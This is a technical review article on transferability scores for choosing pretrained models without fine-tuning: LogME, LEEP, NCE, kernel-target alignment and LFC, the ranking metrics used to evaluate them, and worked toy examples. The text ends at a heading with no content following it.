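# Transferability scores: predicting fine-tuning success from frozen pretrained features

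## Choosing a pretrained model without fine-tuning every candidate

A transferability score predicts how well a pretrained machine-learning model will perform on a new task after further training. Computing the score requires no training. The model runs once over labelled examples from the new task, known as the target dataset, and a formula compares its output with the labels. Researchers have used these scores mainly to choose one model from a large collection, most often for classifying images. Some now ask whether similar quantities can predict how much a strong model gains from training on a weaker model's labels.

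### Features, heads and the cost of fine-tuning

Pretraining means training a network on a large, general dataset, such as ImageNet's labelled photographs or a body of text, before adapting it to a particular use. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual network as a feature extractor, which turns an input into a vector of numbers, and a task head, which turns that vector into a prediction. A new task usually has new labels and so needs a new head.

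The extractor can be used with its weights unchanged. The vectors it produces for the target examples are then its frozen features, and a linear classifier trained on them (or a linear regressor, if the labels are numbers) is a linear head. Full fine-tuning instead trains the new head and all the extractor's weights together on the target dataset. This changes the vectors, so a score computed from frozen features is used to predict the performance of a model whose features will be different.

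The evidence is against using one pretrained model for every task. In *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 23 candidates on 14 medical-scan tasks, and none ranked in the top three on all of them. Seven different models won the nine segmentation tasks, in which a model outlines a structure in the scan. The model that came first at outlining multiple sclerosis lesions came 21st at outlining the arteries inside the skull. Pretraining did not always help either, since a network that started from random weights came second at estimating age from brain scans.

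Fine-tuning every candidate is reliable but slow. A model's accuracy depends on its training settings, above all the learning rate (the size of each update) and the weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero), so a fair trial needs a search over both. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) searched 49 combinations for each pair of model and dataset. The search took 161,000 seconds, or nearly 45 hours, for one common image network on a dataset of aircraft photographs. Computing the LogME score took 50 seconds, including 37 seconds to extract the frozen features, which made it more than 3,000 times faster than the whole search. If the timing covered all 49 combinations, a single run took about 55 minutes, and the score was about 65 times faster than that. With a language model, feature extraction alone took 1,130 seconds, and the speedup over the search fell to 86 times.

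In *Ranking Neural Checkpoints*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2020) used 16 image models to test two forms of training that take less compute than full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for only five epochs (passes over the data) predicted the final order of the models poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.37, where 1 is a perfect order. A linear head trained to convergence reached 0.53, and N-LEEP, a score proposed in the same paper, reached 0.76. The linear head takes only about 18% more compute than N-LEEP when the one pass through the network that every method needs is included. The paper's figures leave out that pass, which makes the difference look like a factor of thousands. N-LEEP's advantage in this experiment is therefore mostly that it ranked the models better.

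Even one pass per model becomes infeasible once the pool grows to tens of thousands of models, according to *ModelLens* (2026). For a pool of ordinary size, Tang and colleagues used a score to shortlist three of their 23 candidates and counted only the fine-tuning of those three. This cut the recorded computing time by 85.8% across seven segmentation tasks, though they did not time the computation of the score's statistics.

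The best-known scores differ in what they compute. NCE and LEEP start from the classes that a pretrained classifier predicts for the target examples. The H-score, TransRate and GBC measure how well the frozen features separate the target classes, and LogME computes how probable the labels are under a Bayesian linear model. Wang and colleagues found little consensus on which of these scores is most reliable.

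### One target and many models, or one model and many targets

Source model selection ranks many pretrained models for one target dataset, while target task selection ranks many target datasets by how well one pretrained model will do on each. The same formula can be used for both because it gives one score for each pair of model and dataset. *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability* (2021), which introduced GBC, tests it on the two problems in separate experiments.

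Success at ranking models on a fixed dataset does not carry over to comparisons across datasets. The number of classes, the number of examples and the label noise are the same for every candidate model when the dataset is fixed, so they cannot by themselves favour one model. They do vary between datasets, and a formula that responds to them in the wrong direction can then reverse the ranking.

In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) tested LogME both for choosing a source dataset and for ranking target tasks. LogME was the best of five scores in 56% of their experiments on choosing a source dataset for image segmentation. To test the ranking of target tasks, they took a single pretrained image classifier and made 100 tasks from each of four datasets, each task using between 2% and 100% of its dataset's classes. LogME's average rank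 correlation with the fine-tuned accuracies was −0.78, which is close to a complete reversal, while a baseline that used only the number of classes got 0.87. The segmentation and classification experiments also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of ranking targets instead of sources. But when every task had half of the classes and the rest of the set-up stayed the same, LogME's average rose to 0.46. Variation in the class count therefore explains much of the failure.

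### Comparing scores with accuracies

Testing a transferability score requires the fine-tuning that the score is meant to avoid. Researchers fully fine-tune every candidate model on the target dataset, then check the scores against the models' accuracy on held-out test examples. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, describe a widely used recipe with four learning rates, five weight decays, 11 image models and six datasets. Running every combination takes about 1,300 training runs.

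Write $S_m$ for the score of model $m$, $T_m$ for its fine-tuned accuracy and $M$ for the number of models. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points $(S_m, T_m)$ lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_m (S_m-\bar S)(T_m-\bar T)}{\sqrt{\sum_m (S_m-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_m (T_m-\bar T)^2}}$$

A score can put every model in the right order and still have a low Pearson correlation, if it rises with accuracy along a curve. Kendall's tau avoids this by using only the order. Each pair of models contributes +1 if the score and the accuracy agree on which is better and −1 if they disagree, and tau is the average:

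$$\tau = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sgn}(S_i-S_j)\,\mathrm{sgn}(T_i-T_j)$$

Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(\tau+1)/2$, so a tau of 0.5 means three pairs in four.

Tau counts a mistake between the two worst models as heavily as one between the two best. The usual remedy comes from research on web search. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, compared ways of ranking the four million or so pages of English Wikipedia by importance. Counting incoming links and running Google's PageRank gave nearly the same pages at the top, yet the tau between the two rankings was only 0.75, because the obscure pages at the bottom came in a noisy order. His weighted tau gives each pair a weight and divides by the total. Without ties, it is

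$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{sgn}(S_i-S_j)\,\mathrm{sgn}(T_i-T_j)}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{r_i+1}+\frac{1}{r_j+1}$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of model $i$, starting from 0 for the best. The weights shown are the default in SciPy, a Python library whose implementation You and colleagues point to. By default it computes the value once with ranks from each of the two lists and averages the results. Singh and colleagues print the formula with the number of pairs as the divisor, which would give a perfect ranking of 11 models only 0.55. Their reported values run as high as 0.99, so they evidently computed the normalised version.

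Relative top-1 accuracy, or Rel@1, is the fine-tuned accuracy of the model with the highest transferability score, divided by the best fine-tuned accuracy in the pool. It does not measure how well the score ranks the other models.

An example with four models shows how far these measures can diverge. The accuracies and the two scores are invented.

| Model | Fine-tuned accuracy | First score | Second score |
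|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | 0.85 | 4 | 3 |
| R | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| S | 0.70 | 1 | 2 |

The first score ranks Q above P, so the best model is not in first place. The second ranks P first but swaps R and S, the two weakest models. Each score puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 for both. In the weighted version, the pair of P and Q has weight 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, the pair of R and S has weight 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.58, and all six pairs together have weight 6.25. The first score gets (6.25 − 3)/6.25 = 0.52 and the second gets (6.25 − 1.17)/6.25 = 0.81.

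| Measure | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weighted tau | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Rel@1 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

A tau of 0.67 would be a good result in practice (Tang and colleagues averaged 0.43 on segmentation with their own method), but here choosing a model by the score that reaches it loses five points of accuracy. Pearson correlation is even higher for the score that picks the wrong model. The pool is also very small, so a random ordering of its four models has a 4 in 24 chance of reaching a tau of 0.67 or better. Published pools are larger, but often contain only about ten models. SciPy gives no p-value for weighted tau because the statistic's distribution under random ordering is unknown.

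The example also shows a mistake in how You and colleagues interpret their results. They apply $(\tau+1)/2$ to weighted tau and conclude from a value of 0.5 that the higher-scoring of two models is better at least 75% of the time. The formula holds only for unweighted tau. The first score above has a weighted tau of 0.52, which the formula would convert to 76%, but it orders five of the six pairs correctly, or 83%.

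Real experiments show similar divergences. When Li and colleagues ranked image models of different architectures, LEEP had a tau of 0.45, while a linear head trained for one epoch had 0.14. Yet the models that LEEP picked averaged 97.4% of the best accuracy, against 98.2% for the linear head. Tang and colleagues' method ordered models for whole-scan predictions, such as diagnosis or survival, better than the conventional scores they compared it with, but its three-model shortlist did not contain the best model on any of the five tasks. The choice of measure can also change which score ranks first. *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation* (2021), which introduced TransRate, reported the highest weighted tau for TransRate on 10 of 12 target datasets, but the highest Pearson correlation for the H-score on 8.

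Rel@1, however, hardly distinguishes one score from another when all the candidate models are good. In Li and colleagues' test on different architectures, N-LEEP found the best model on only one task in four, yet its picks averaged 99.66% of the best accuracy. Such a near miss does little harm. On Caltech, a dataset of object photographs, *LEAD* (2025) lists five scores with weighted tau values from 0.41 to 0.78 but relative accuracies all between 0.99 and 1.

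Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, encountered the same difficulty in a related problem, where a written description of the task is the only information available for choosing an image-text matching model. They use simple regret, which is the best accuracy minus the accuracy of the chosen model. They also divide regret by the range of accuracies in the pool, excluding unusually weak models because even one could widen the range enough to make every choice look good. The first score in the example has a regret of 0.05, a quarter of the distance between the best model and the worst. That sounds much worse than a relative accuracy of 0.94, but it is probably the fairer description for someone who will use only the top-ranked model. Weighted tau is more useful to someone who can fine-tune several of the top candidates, although it does not guarantee that they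 include the best one.

### Two toy models

The formulas behind the scores are easier to follow on a dataset small enough for hand calculation. Suppose that a target dataset has four examples, two of each class, and that two pretrained models produce these frozen features for them:

| Example | Label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | + | (1, −1) | (1, −3) |
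| 3 | − | (−1, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| 4 | − | (−1, −1) | (−1, −3) |

Under both models, the first coordinate determines the label, so a linear head with weights (1, 0) classifies all four examples correctly. The second coordinate is irrelevant to the label, since each class has one example above zero and one below. The models differ only in the variance of this second coordinate, which is 1 for A and 9 for B. The first coordinate therefore accounts for half of the total variance in A's features and a tenth in B's.

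B's features are A's with the second coordinate multiplied by three, and a linear head can cancel that factor by dividing one weight by three. A score that depends only on how accurately some linear head can classify the examples must therefore be the same for both models, but one based on distances or inner products between examples can be higher for A. The toy data include no fine-tuned accuracies, so they cannot show which score is right.

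## Kernel-target alignment as a measure of how learnable a task is (2001–2022)

Scores based on inner products between examples are older than the fine-tuning of deep networks. Around 2000, many classifiers were kernel methods, such as the support vector machine. A kernel is a function that returns the inner product of two examples' feature vectors, and a kernel method uses the data only through these inner products. The user had to choose the kernel, and a poor choice could make a task hard to learn. In *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001), Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues proposed a score for comparing kernels before training a classifier on any of them. Choosing a pretrained model by its frozen features is much the same problem, since each model's features define a kernel.

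### Comparing inner products with labels

For $n$ examples with feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the kernel matrix $K$ contains the inner product of every pair, $K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$. If the labels are +1 and −1, the matrix $yy^\top$ has +1 for each pair with the same label and −1 for each pair with different labels. Cristianini and colleagues treat this as the ideal kernel for the task. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices:

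$$A(K,y) = \frac{\langle K, yy^\top\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|yy^\top\|} = \frac{y^\top K y}{n\,\|K\|}$$

The inner product of two matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying all the features by a constant does not change the alignment.

The two toy models have these kernel matrices:

$$K_A = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix} \qquad K_B = \begin{pmatrix} 10&-8&8&-10\\-8&10&-10&8\\8&-10&10&-8\\-10&8&-8&10\end{pmatrix}$$

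Model B gives examples 1 and 2 an inner product of −8 although they share a label, and examples 1 and 3 an inner product of 8 although their labels differ. Both kernel matrices have an inner product of 16 with $yy^\top$, whose norm is 4. But the norm of $K_A$ is 5.7 and the norm of $K_B$ is 36.2, so the alignment is 16/(4 × 5.7) = 0.71 for A and 16/(4 × 36.2) = 0.11 for B.

Eigenvectors give another way to read these numbers. The eigenvectors of $K$ are perpendicular patterns of values over the $n$ examples, and each eigenvalue $\mu_i$ measures how much of the features' variation follows that pattern. In the toy data one eigenvector is the label pattern itself, with eigenvalue 4 under both models. The other is the irrelevant second coordinate, with eigenvalue 4 under A and 36 under B. If $c_i$ is the share of the label vector's squared length that lies along eigenvector $i$, the alignment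 is

$$A(K,y) = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}}$$

which gives 4/√(16 + 16) for A and 4/√(16 + 1296) for B.

### Centring and the error bounds

This definition can be misleading when the features are not centred on zero. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, give an example in which a fraction $q$ of the points lie at (−1, 0) with label −1 and the rest lie at (1, 0) with label +1. Their kernel is $x \cdot x' + 1$, where the 1 acts as a constant extra feature. A vertical line separates the classes for any $q$, yet the alignment is $\sqrt{q^2 + (1-q)^2}$. This equals 0.71 when the classes are balanced and 0.91 when 90% of the points have the same label, so a task can score higher merely because its classes are unbalanced.

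Their remedy is to subtract the mean feature vector from every example before taking inner products. In matrix form,

$$K_c = \left(I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right) K \left(I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Centring the label matrix in the same way brings the alignment in their example to 1 whenever both classes are present. The toy features already have a mean of zero and the classes are balanced, so A and B keep their values.

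Cortes and colleagues also measured the correlation between alignment and the accuracy of several kernels on five datasets. For centred alignment, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.998. Uncentred alignment did almost as well on three of the datasets, but on the splice dataset its correlation was −0.45, compared with 0.95 after centring.

They prove that the centred alignment of a sample approaches its value for the whole population at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. They also bound the error of a very simple classifier, which labels a new example by a vote of all the others, each weighted by its centred inner product with the new one. If $\rho$ is the population's centred alignment, the classifier's error rate $R$ satisfies

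$$R \le 1 - \frac{\rho}{\Gamma}$$

Each example has a mean squared inner product with the rest of the population, and $\Gamma$ is the square root of the ratio of the largest of these values to their average. It is 1 if the values are all equal and larger otherwise. Cristianini and colleagues had published a similar bound, but Cortes and colleagues found that its proof tacitly assumed $\Gamma = 1$.

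The toy data satisfy that assumption. If the four examples are the whole population, the upper bound on the error rate is 29% for A and 89% for B. Yet the vote classifies all four examples correctly under either model, because the contributions of the irrelevant coordinate cancel. High alignment (with a moderate $\Gamma$) therefore guarantees that an accurate classifier exists, but low alignment does not rule one out.

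A high alignment also means less if someone has tuned the kernel to produce it. Cristianini and colleagues reweighted the eigenvectors of a kernel to raise its alignment on part of a breast cancer dataset. When they used half of the examples for tuning, alignment on the remaining examples rose from 0.084 to 0.181. When they used a fifth, alignment rose from 0.072 to 0.273 on the tuning examples but fell from 0.081 to 0.034 on the rest. Choosing among 30 pretrained models carries much less risk of this kind of overfitting, because the sampling error in their analysis grows only with the logarithm of the number of kernels.

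### Why an irrelevant direction can slow learning

A linear head can ignore B's second coordinate, so B's low alignment matters only if something limits how freely the head can use the features. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to the squared error, imposes such a limit. With a penalty of $\lambda$, it fits the fraction

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + \lambda}$$

of the labels' component along eigenvector $i$. Patterns with large eigenvalues need only small weights and cost little, while patterns with small eigenvalues need large weights.

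Dividing B's kernel matrix by five gives both toy models the same total variance, with a trace (the sum of the diagonal) of 8. B's eigenvalues are then 0.8 for the label pattern and 7.2 for the irrelevant one. With a penalty of 1, ridge regression fits 4/5 = 80% of the label pattern under A and 0.8/1.8 = 44% under B.

Without the rescaling, the label pattern has eigenvalue 4 under both models, and ridge regression fits 80% of it in each case. B's disadvantage on these four examples depends on setting the penalty in proportion to the total variance, and it disappears as the penalty approaches zero. Stopping gradient descent early has an effect similar to a penalty, because small gradient steps fit each eigenvector at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. After the rescaling, B needs five times as many steps as A to fit the labels equally well.

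### Learning curves from the full spectrum

Fitting the training labels is not the same as predicting new ones. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, used a method from statistical physics to derive the expected squared error on new data after training on $n$ examples. Their formula describes the limit of large datasets. When the labels contain no noise, it can be written as

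$$E(n) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i p_i \left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + n\eta_i}\right)^2$$

$$\kappa = \lambda + \sum_i \frac{\kappa\,\eta_i}{\kappa + n\eta_i}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_i \frac{n\,\eta_i^2}{(\kappa+n\eta_i)^2}$$

Here $\eta_i$ is an eigenvalue of the kernel over the whole population (roughly $\mu_i/n$ in a large sample), and $p_i$ is the label power along the corresponding eigenvector, the part of the labels' mean square that the eigenvector accounts for. The effective penalty $\kappa$ is larger than $\lambda$ because a limited sample restricts what the regression can learn even without an explicit penalty.

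The squared factor stays near 1 while $n\eta_i$ is much smaller than $\kappa$ and falls towards 0 once $n\eta_i$ is much larger. Kernel regression therefore learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first and needs more data for the rest. A task is easy for a kernel if most of its label power lies along the leading eigenvectors. Canatar and colleagues measure this with the cumulative power, the share of the label power in the first $k$ eigenvectors. If two noiseless tasks use the same inputs and kernel, and one has higher cumulative power at every $k$, that task has lower error relative to its total label power at every dataset size.

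They tested the formula on handwritten digits with a kernel derived from a two-layer neural network. Learning to tell 0 from 1 took fewer examples than learning to tell 8 from 9. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks, but the cumulative power rose faster for 0 and 1. A comparison of digits with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, gave the same result with a different kernel. In both experiments the predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones. However, the predictions used eigenvectors and label power computed from the whole dataset, so they explain why one task is easier than another but are not forecasts from a small labelled sample.

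The formula also helps show what a single alignment value leaves out. Suppose a third model, C, has all its variance in one pattern, with eigenvalue 8, and 71% of the label power lies along this pattern. The other 29% lies where the features do not vary. C's alignment is 0.71, the same as A's. With a penalty of 1, ridge regression leaves 4% of the label power unexplained under A and 30% under C, and no amount of data will bring C below 29%. With a penalty of 40, it leaves 83% under A and 78% under C. More data have much the same effect as a smaller penalty, since the squared factor depends on $\kappa/n$. C may therefore be the better choice for a small dataset and A for a large one, even though their alignments are equal.

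### Estimating the error from a sample

Generalised cross-validation, a method from the 1970s, estimates the error on new data using only the training sample. For ridge regression it divides the mean squared training error by a correction:

$$\mathrm{GCV} = \frac{\text{training error}}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu_i}\right)^2}$$

The bracket is the fraction of the labels that the regression leaves unfitted along each eigenvector, averaged over the eigenvectors. If the kernel is flexible enough to fit almost any labels, this fraction is close to zero, and the division scales up a training error that would otherwise look too good. On the rescaled toy data with a penalty of 1, the estimate is 0.04/0.36 = 0.11 for A and 0.31/0.45 = 0.69 for B. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. As the penalty shrinks, both estimates go to zero, so someone who tuned the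 penalty for each model would find no difference between A and B, despite their very different alignments.

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested this estimator on kernels taken from real image networks. They used the gradients of the network's output in place of its features. For a small change in the weights from their pretrained values $w_0$, the output is approximately

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

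This is a linear model whose feature vector is the gradient, with one entry for every weight in the network. The inner products of these gradients form the neural tangent kernel:

$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x; w_0)\cdot\nabla_w f(x'; w_0)$$

The gradient of a linear head's output with respect to its weights is the frozen feature vector. The kernel of the frozen features is therefore one part of the tangent kernel, and the layers below the head contribute the rest. In practice, fine-tuning may move the weights too far for the tangent-kernel approximation to hold.

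The networks had between 18 and 101 layers. Most were pretrained on ImageNet and given a new random output layer, and one had random weights throughout. Wei and colleagues ran ridge regression on the tangent kernels for five image datasets, with many dataset sizes and penalties, and compared the estimated error with the true error on test images. Over 90% of the estimates had absolute and relative errors of at most 0.09. They also tried a formula that uses the eigenvalues but not how the labels align with the eigenvectors, and a measure based on the size of the fitted weights. The table gives each method's correlation with the true error.

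| Dataset and network | Cross-validation | Eigenvalues only | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 18 layers, random weights | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, 34 layers, pretrained | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, 50 layers, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, 101 layers, pretrained | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

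The eigenvalue formula did this poorly even though Wei and colleagues had fitted its two free parameters to the true errors. Weight size correlates with error in the wrong direction, because the weights grow with more data while the error falls.

Each correlation in the table covers one network on one dataset at different sample sizes and penalties, so the experiment doesn't show that the estimator can rank different networks. The estimate is also for kernel regression, not fine-tuning, although the two were fairly close in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the tangent kernel had a test error of 19.0%, against 15.9% for full fine-tuning and 33.9% for a linear model on the frozen features. The tangent kernel was closer to fine-tuning than the linear model was on all four datasets with results for all three methods.

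Cristianini and colleagues had associated high alignment with a peaked spectrum, in which a few eigenvalues dominate. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, however, the eigenvalues of pretrained networks fell off more slowly than those of random ones, which on its own would make learning slower. Pretrained networks still learned faster because more of the label power lay along the leading eigenvectors. At the measured rates, doubling the number of examples cut the 18-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 by about 4% with random weights and 11% with pretrained weights.

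### Choosing models by features or gradients

Deshpande, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning*, turned alignment into a score for pretrained networks. They start from the linear approximation above. If the initial outputs are close to zero, the training loss at first falls at a rate proportional to $y^\top \Theta y$, the numerator of the alignment. Test error is harder to pin down. They borrow a bound proportional to

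$$y^\top \Theta^{-1} y = \sum_i \frac{(y\cdot v_i)^2}{\mu_i}$$

where $v_i$ and $\mu_i$ are now the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $\Theta$. The bound was proved for wide networks with random weights, and Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that it may be meaningless for a deep pretrained one.

They use an inequality to show that a small value of $y^\top\Theta^{-1}y$ implies a large value of $y^\top\Theta y$. The converse does not hold, because a small component of the labels along an eigenvector with a tiny eigenvalue can make the bound very large while barely changing the initial speed. Using the initial speed to predict test accuracy therefore relies on their expectation that a high initial speed usually accompanies a small bound.

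Their label-gradient correlation (LGC) is the Pearson correlation between the entries of $\Theta$ and the entries of a label matrix, which has +1 for each pair of examples in the same class and −1 for every other pair, however many classes there are. Gradients for all the weights would be very high-dimensional, so LGC uses only those of the last convolutional layer, compressed by random projection. Label-feature correlation (LFC) replaces $\Theta$ with the kernel matrix of the frozen features. To justify the replacement, they assume that the features at each layer are uncorrelated with the gradients arriving from the layers above.

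LFC and alignment both give 0.71 for toy model A and 0.11 for B, but they differ when the features are not centred. A Pearson correlation subtracts the average of all the kernel's entries, whereas Cortes and colleagues subtract the mean feature vector. They considered the Pearson version in 2012 and rejected it as not directly relevant to linear prediction. Adding 5 to the first coordinate of every example under A leaves the centred alignment at 0.71 but lowers LFC to 0.14, even though a linear head can absorb the shift in its intercept. Image networks commonly output features that are never negative, so the mean is likely to be far from zero.

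LFC still did well in Deshpande and colleagues' own tests. They trained 30 networks of two architectures on eight source datasets, of subjects such as food, aerial images and landmarks, and fine-tuned them on various target tasks. Trying the models in the order ranked by either LFC or LGC would find the best one in fewer than seven trials on average, while a random order would take about 15. Among the scores they compared, LFC had the highest rank correlation with fine-tuned accuracy.

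Computing LFC for all 30 models took 0.41 times as long as fine-tuning one ImageNet network. LGC took 8.65 times as long as that fine-tuning run, or about 21 times as long as LFC, and did not rank the models better. However, LGC used only a compressed part of the tangent kernel, so this result is weak evidence about the full kernel. Computing LFC and then fine-tuning its top three models took about as long as 5.6 such runs, compared with 48 for fine-tuning all 30.

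LEEP also needed fewer than seven trials and took a twentieth of LFC's computing time, but it requires a model with a source classifier, while LFC needs only features and labels. Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021) point out in *Newer is not always better* that scores like LFC also work for models pretrained without labels.

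## Scores from the source classifier's predictions (2019–2021)

Kernel scores use only a model's features, but many pretrained image models still have the head from their original training, which assigns every input to one of the source classes, such as ImageNet's 1,000 categories. These classes can be useful even if they differ from those of the target task. If a model labels most of the target's lorries as fire engines and most of its cats as tabbies, the source labels separate lorries from cats. NCE and LEEP measure how well the source labels predict the target labels.

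### Counting pairs of labels

Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, began with a case that needs no model at all. They assumed that every image has a label for both tasks, for example the identity of a face and whether the person is smiling. Let $z_i$ be the source label of example $i$ and $y_i$ its target label. Counting gives $\hat P(y,z)$, the fraction of examples with target label $y$ and source label $z$, and from it $\hat P(y\mid z)$, the fraction of the examples with source label $z$ that have target label $y$. The conditional entropy $H(Y|Z)$ is the uncertainty about the target label that remains once the source label is known. Negative conditional entropy, or NCE, reverses its sign so that higher is better:

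$$\mathrm{NCE} = -H(Y|Z) = \sum_{y,z}\hat P(y,z)\log \hat P(y\mid z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log \hat P(y_i\mid z_i)$$

NCE is 0 if each source label always occurs with the same target label. If the source labels carry no information about the target, NCE equals minus the entropy of the target labels, which is −0.69 for two equally common classes (with natural logarithms).

The justification for NCE comes from building a target classifier out of the source classifier. Suppose that the source classifier gives example $i$ the probability $p_i(z)$ of having source label $z$. Averaging the table $\hat P(y\mid z)$ over these probabilities turns them into probabilities of the target labels. The average log-likelihood of the true target labels is then

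$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \sum_z \hat P(y_i\mid z)\,p_i(z) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \hat P(y_i\mid z_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_i(z_i)$$

The inequality holds because the right-hand side keeps only one term of each inner sum, the one for the true source label. The first part of the right-hand side is NCE, and the second is the source classifier's log-likelihood. The best new head on the frozen features must do at least as well as this bound, provided the heads considered include the constructed classifier. A linear head cannot in general reproduce that classifier, so Tran and colleagues suggest treating it as an extra candidate and keeping whichever of the two fits better.

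For a single source task, the second part of the bound is the same for every target, so only NCE changes the bound between targets. This supports using NCE for target task selection. In source model selection, the second part differs between models, and NCE does not include it. The theorem also concerns the fit to the training data, not test accuracy.

Tran and colleagues tested NCE on 437 yes-or-no attributes of faces, animals and birds. They trained an 18-layer network on one attribute, froze it, and trained a linear support vector machine on its features for each other attribute in the same dataset. In every example they show, conditional entropy correlated significantly with test error. Some of this correlation probably comes from class balance, because a rare attribute such as baldness has low entropy and a classifier can be highly accurate on it by always predicting no. The entropy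 of the target labels alone also correlated significantly with the error of networks trained from scratch.

Their face-recognition experiment helps separate the two effects. The source labels were the identities of the 10,177 people in the dataset, and the frozen features came from a network trained to recognise other people. The table compares linear classifiers trained on those features with networks trained from scratch for each attribute.

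| Attribute | Entropy of attribute | Entropy given identity | Accuracy, frozen features | Accuracy, own network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.679 | 0.017 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Big lips | 0.552 | 0.161 | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Smiling | 0.693 | 0.521 | 90.9% | 93.3% |
| Mouth open | 0.693 | 0.551 | 90.1% | 94.3% |

"Male" and "smiling" are both close to balanced, so class balance cannot explain the difference between them. Knowing who a person is almost determines the "male" label but gives little information about "smiling", and the frozen features did better on "male". "Big lips" is an exception, with low conditional entropy but poor accuracy. A network trained for that attribute did no better, so the difficulty probably lies in the images or in inconsistent labels, neither of which NCE measures.

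Computing the conditional entropy took less than a second even with more than 10,000 source labels. Taskonomy, an earlier project that measured transfer between 26 tasks by training networks, used over 47,000 GPU hours.

### From hard labels to probabilities

Target images rarely come with labels for the source task, so *LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) uses the source classifier's predictions instead. The score, short for log expected empirical prediction, is computed in three steps.

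First, the source classifier runs once over the target images and gives each one a probability $p_i(z)$ for every source label. These probabilities may make little sense as descriptions of the images. Second, adding them up within each target class gives a soft version of the table of counts:

$$\hat P(y,z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} p_i(z), \qquad \hat P(y\mid z)=\frac{\hat P(y,z)}{\sum_{y'}\hat P(y',z)}$$

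Third, the table converts each image's source probabilities into target probabilities, as in Tran and colleagues' proof. LEEP is the average log-likelihood of the true labels:

$$\mathrm{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sum_z \hat P(y_i\mid z)\,p_i(z)$$

Take four target examples, two of class a and two of class b, and a source classifier with two labels.

| Example | Target class | Probability of old label 1 | Probability of old label 2 | Resulting probability of true class |
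|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | a | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | b | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 4 | b | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.78 |

The joint probability of class a and old label 1 is (0.9 + 0.8)/4 = 0.425, and that of class b and old label 1 is (0.2 + 0.1)/4 = 0.075. Given old label 1, the probability of class a is 0.425/0.5 = 0.85 and that of class b is 0.15. For old label 2, these probabilities are reversed. The first example has probability 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78 of belonging to class a, and the second has 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71. By symmetry, the two class b examples have the same probabilities of belonging to class b. LEEP is the average log of these probabilities, (ln 0.78 + ln 0.71)/2 = −0.30.

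To compute NCE for a pretrained model, Nguyen and colleagues give each image the source label with the highest probability. Both examples of class a then have label 1 and both of class b have label 2, so NCE is 0, its highest possible value. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, NCE would still be 0 because each image would keep the same label. LEEP would drop to −0.69, almost the value for a source classifier that distinguishes the classes no better than chance.

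### The bounds on LEEP

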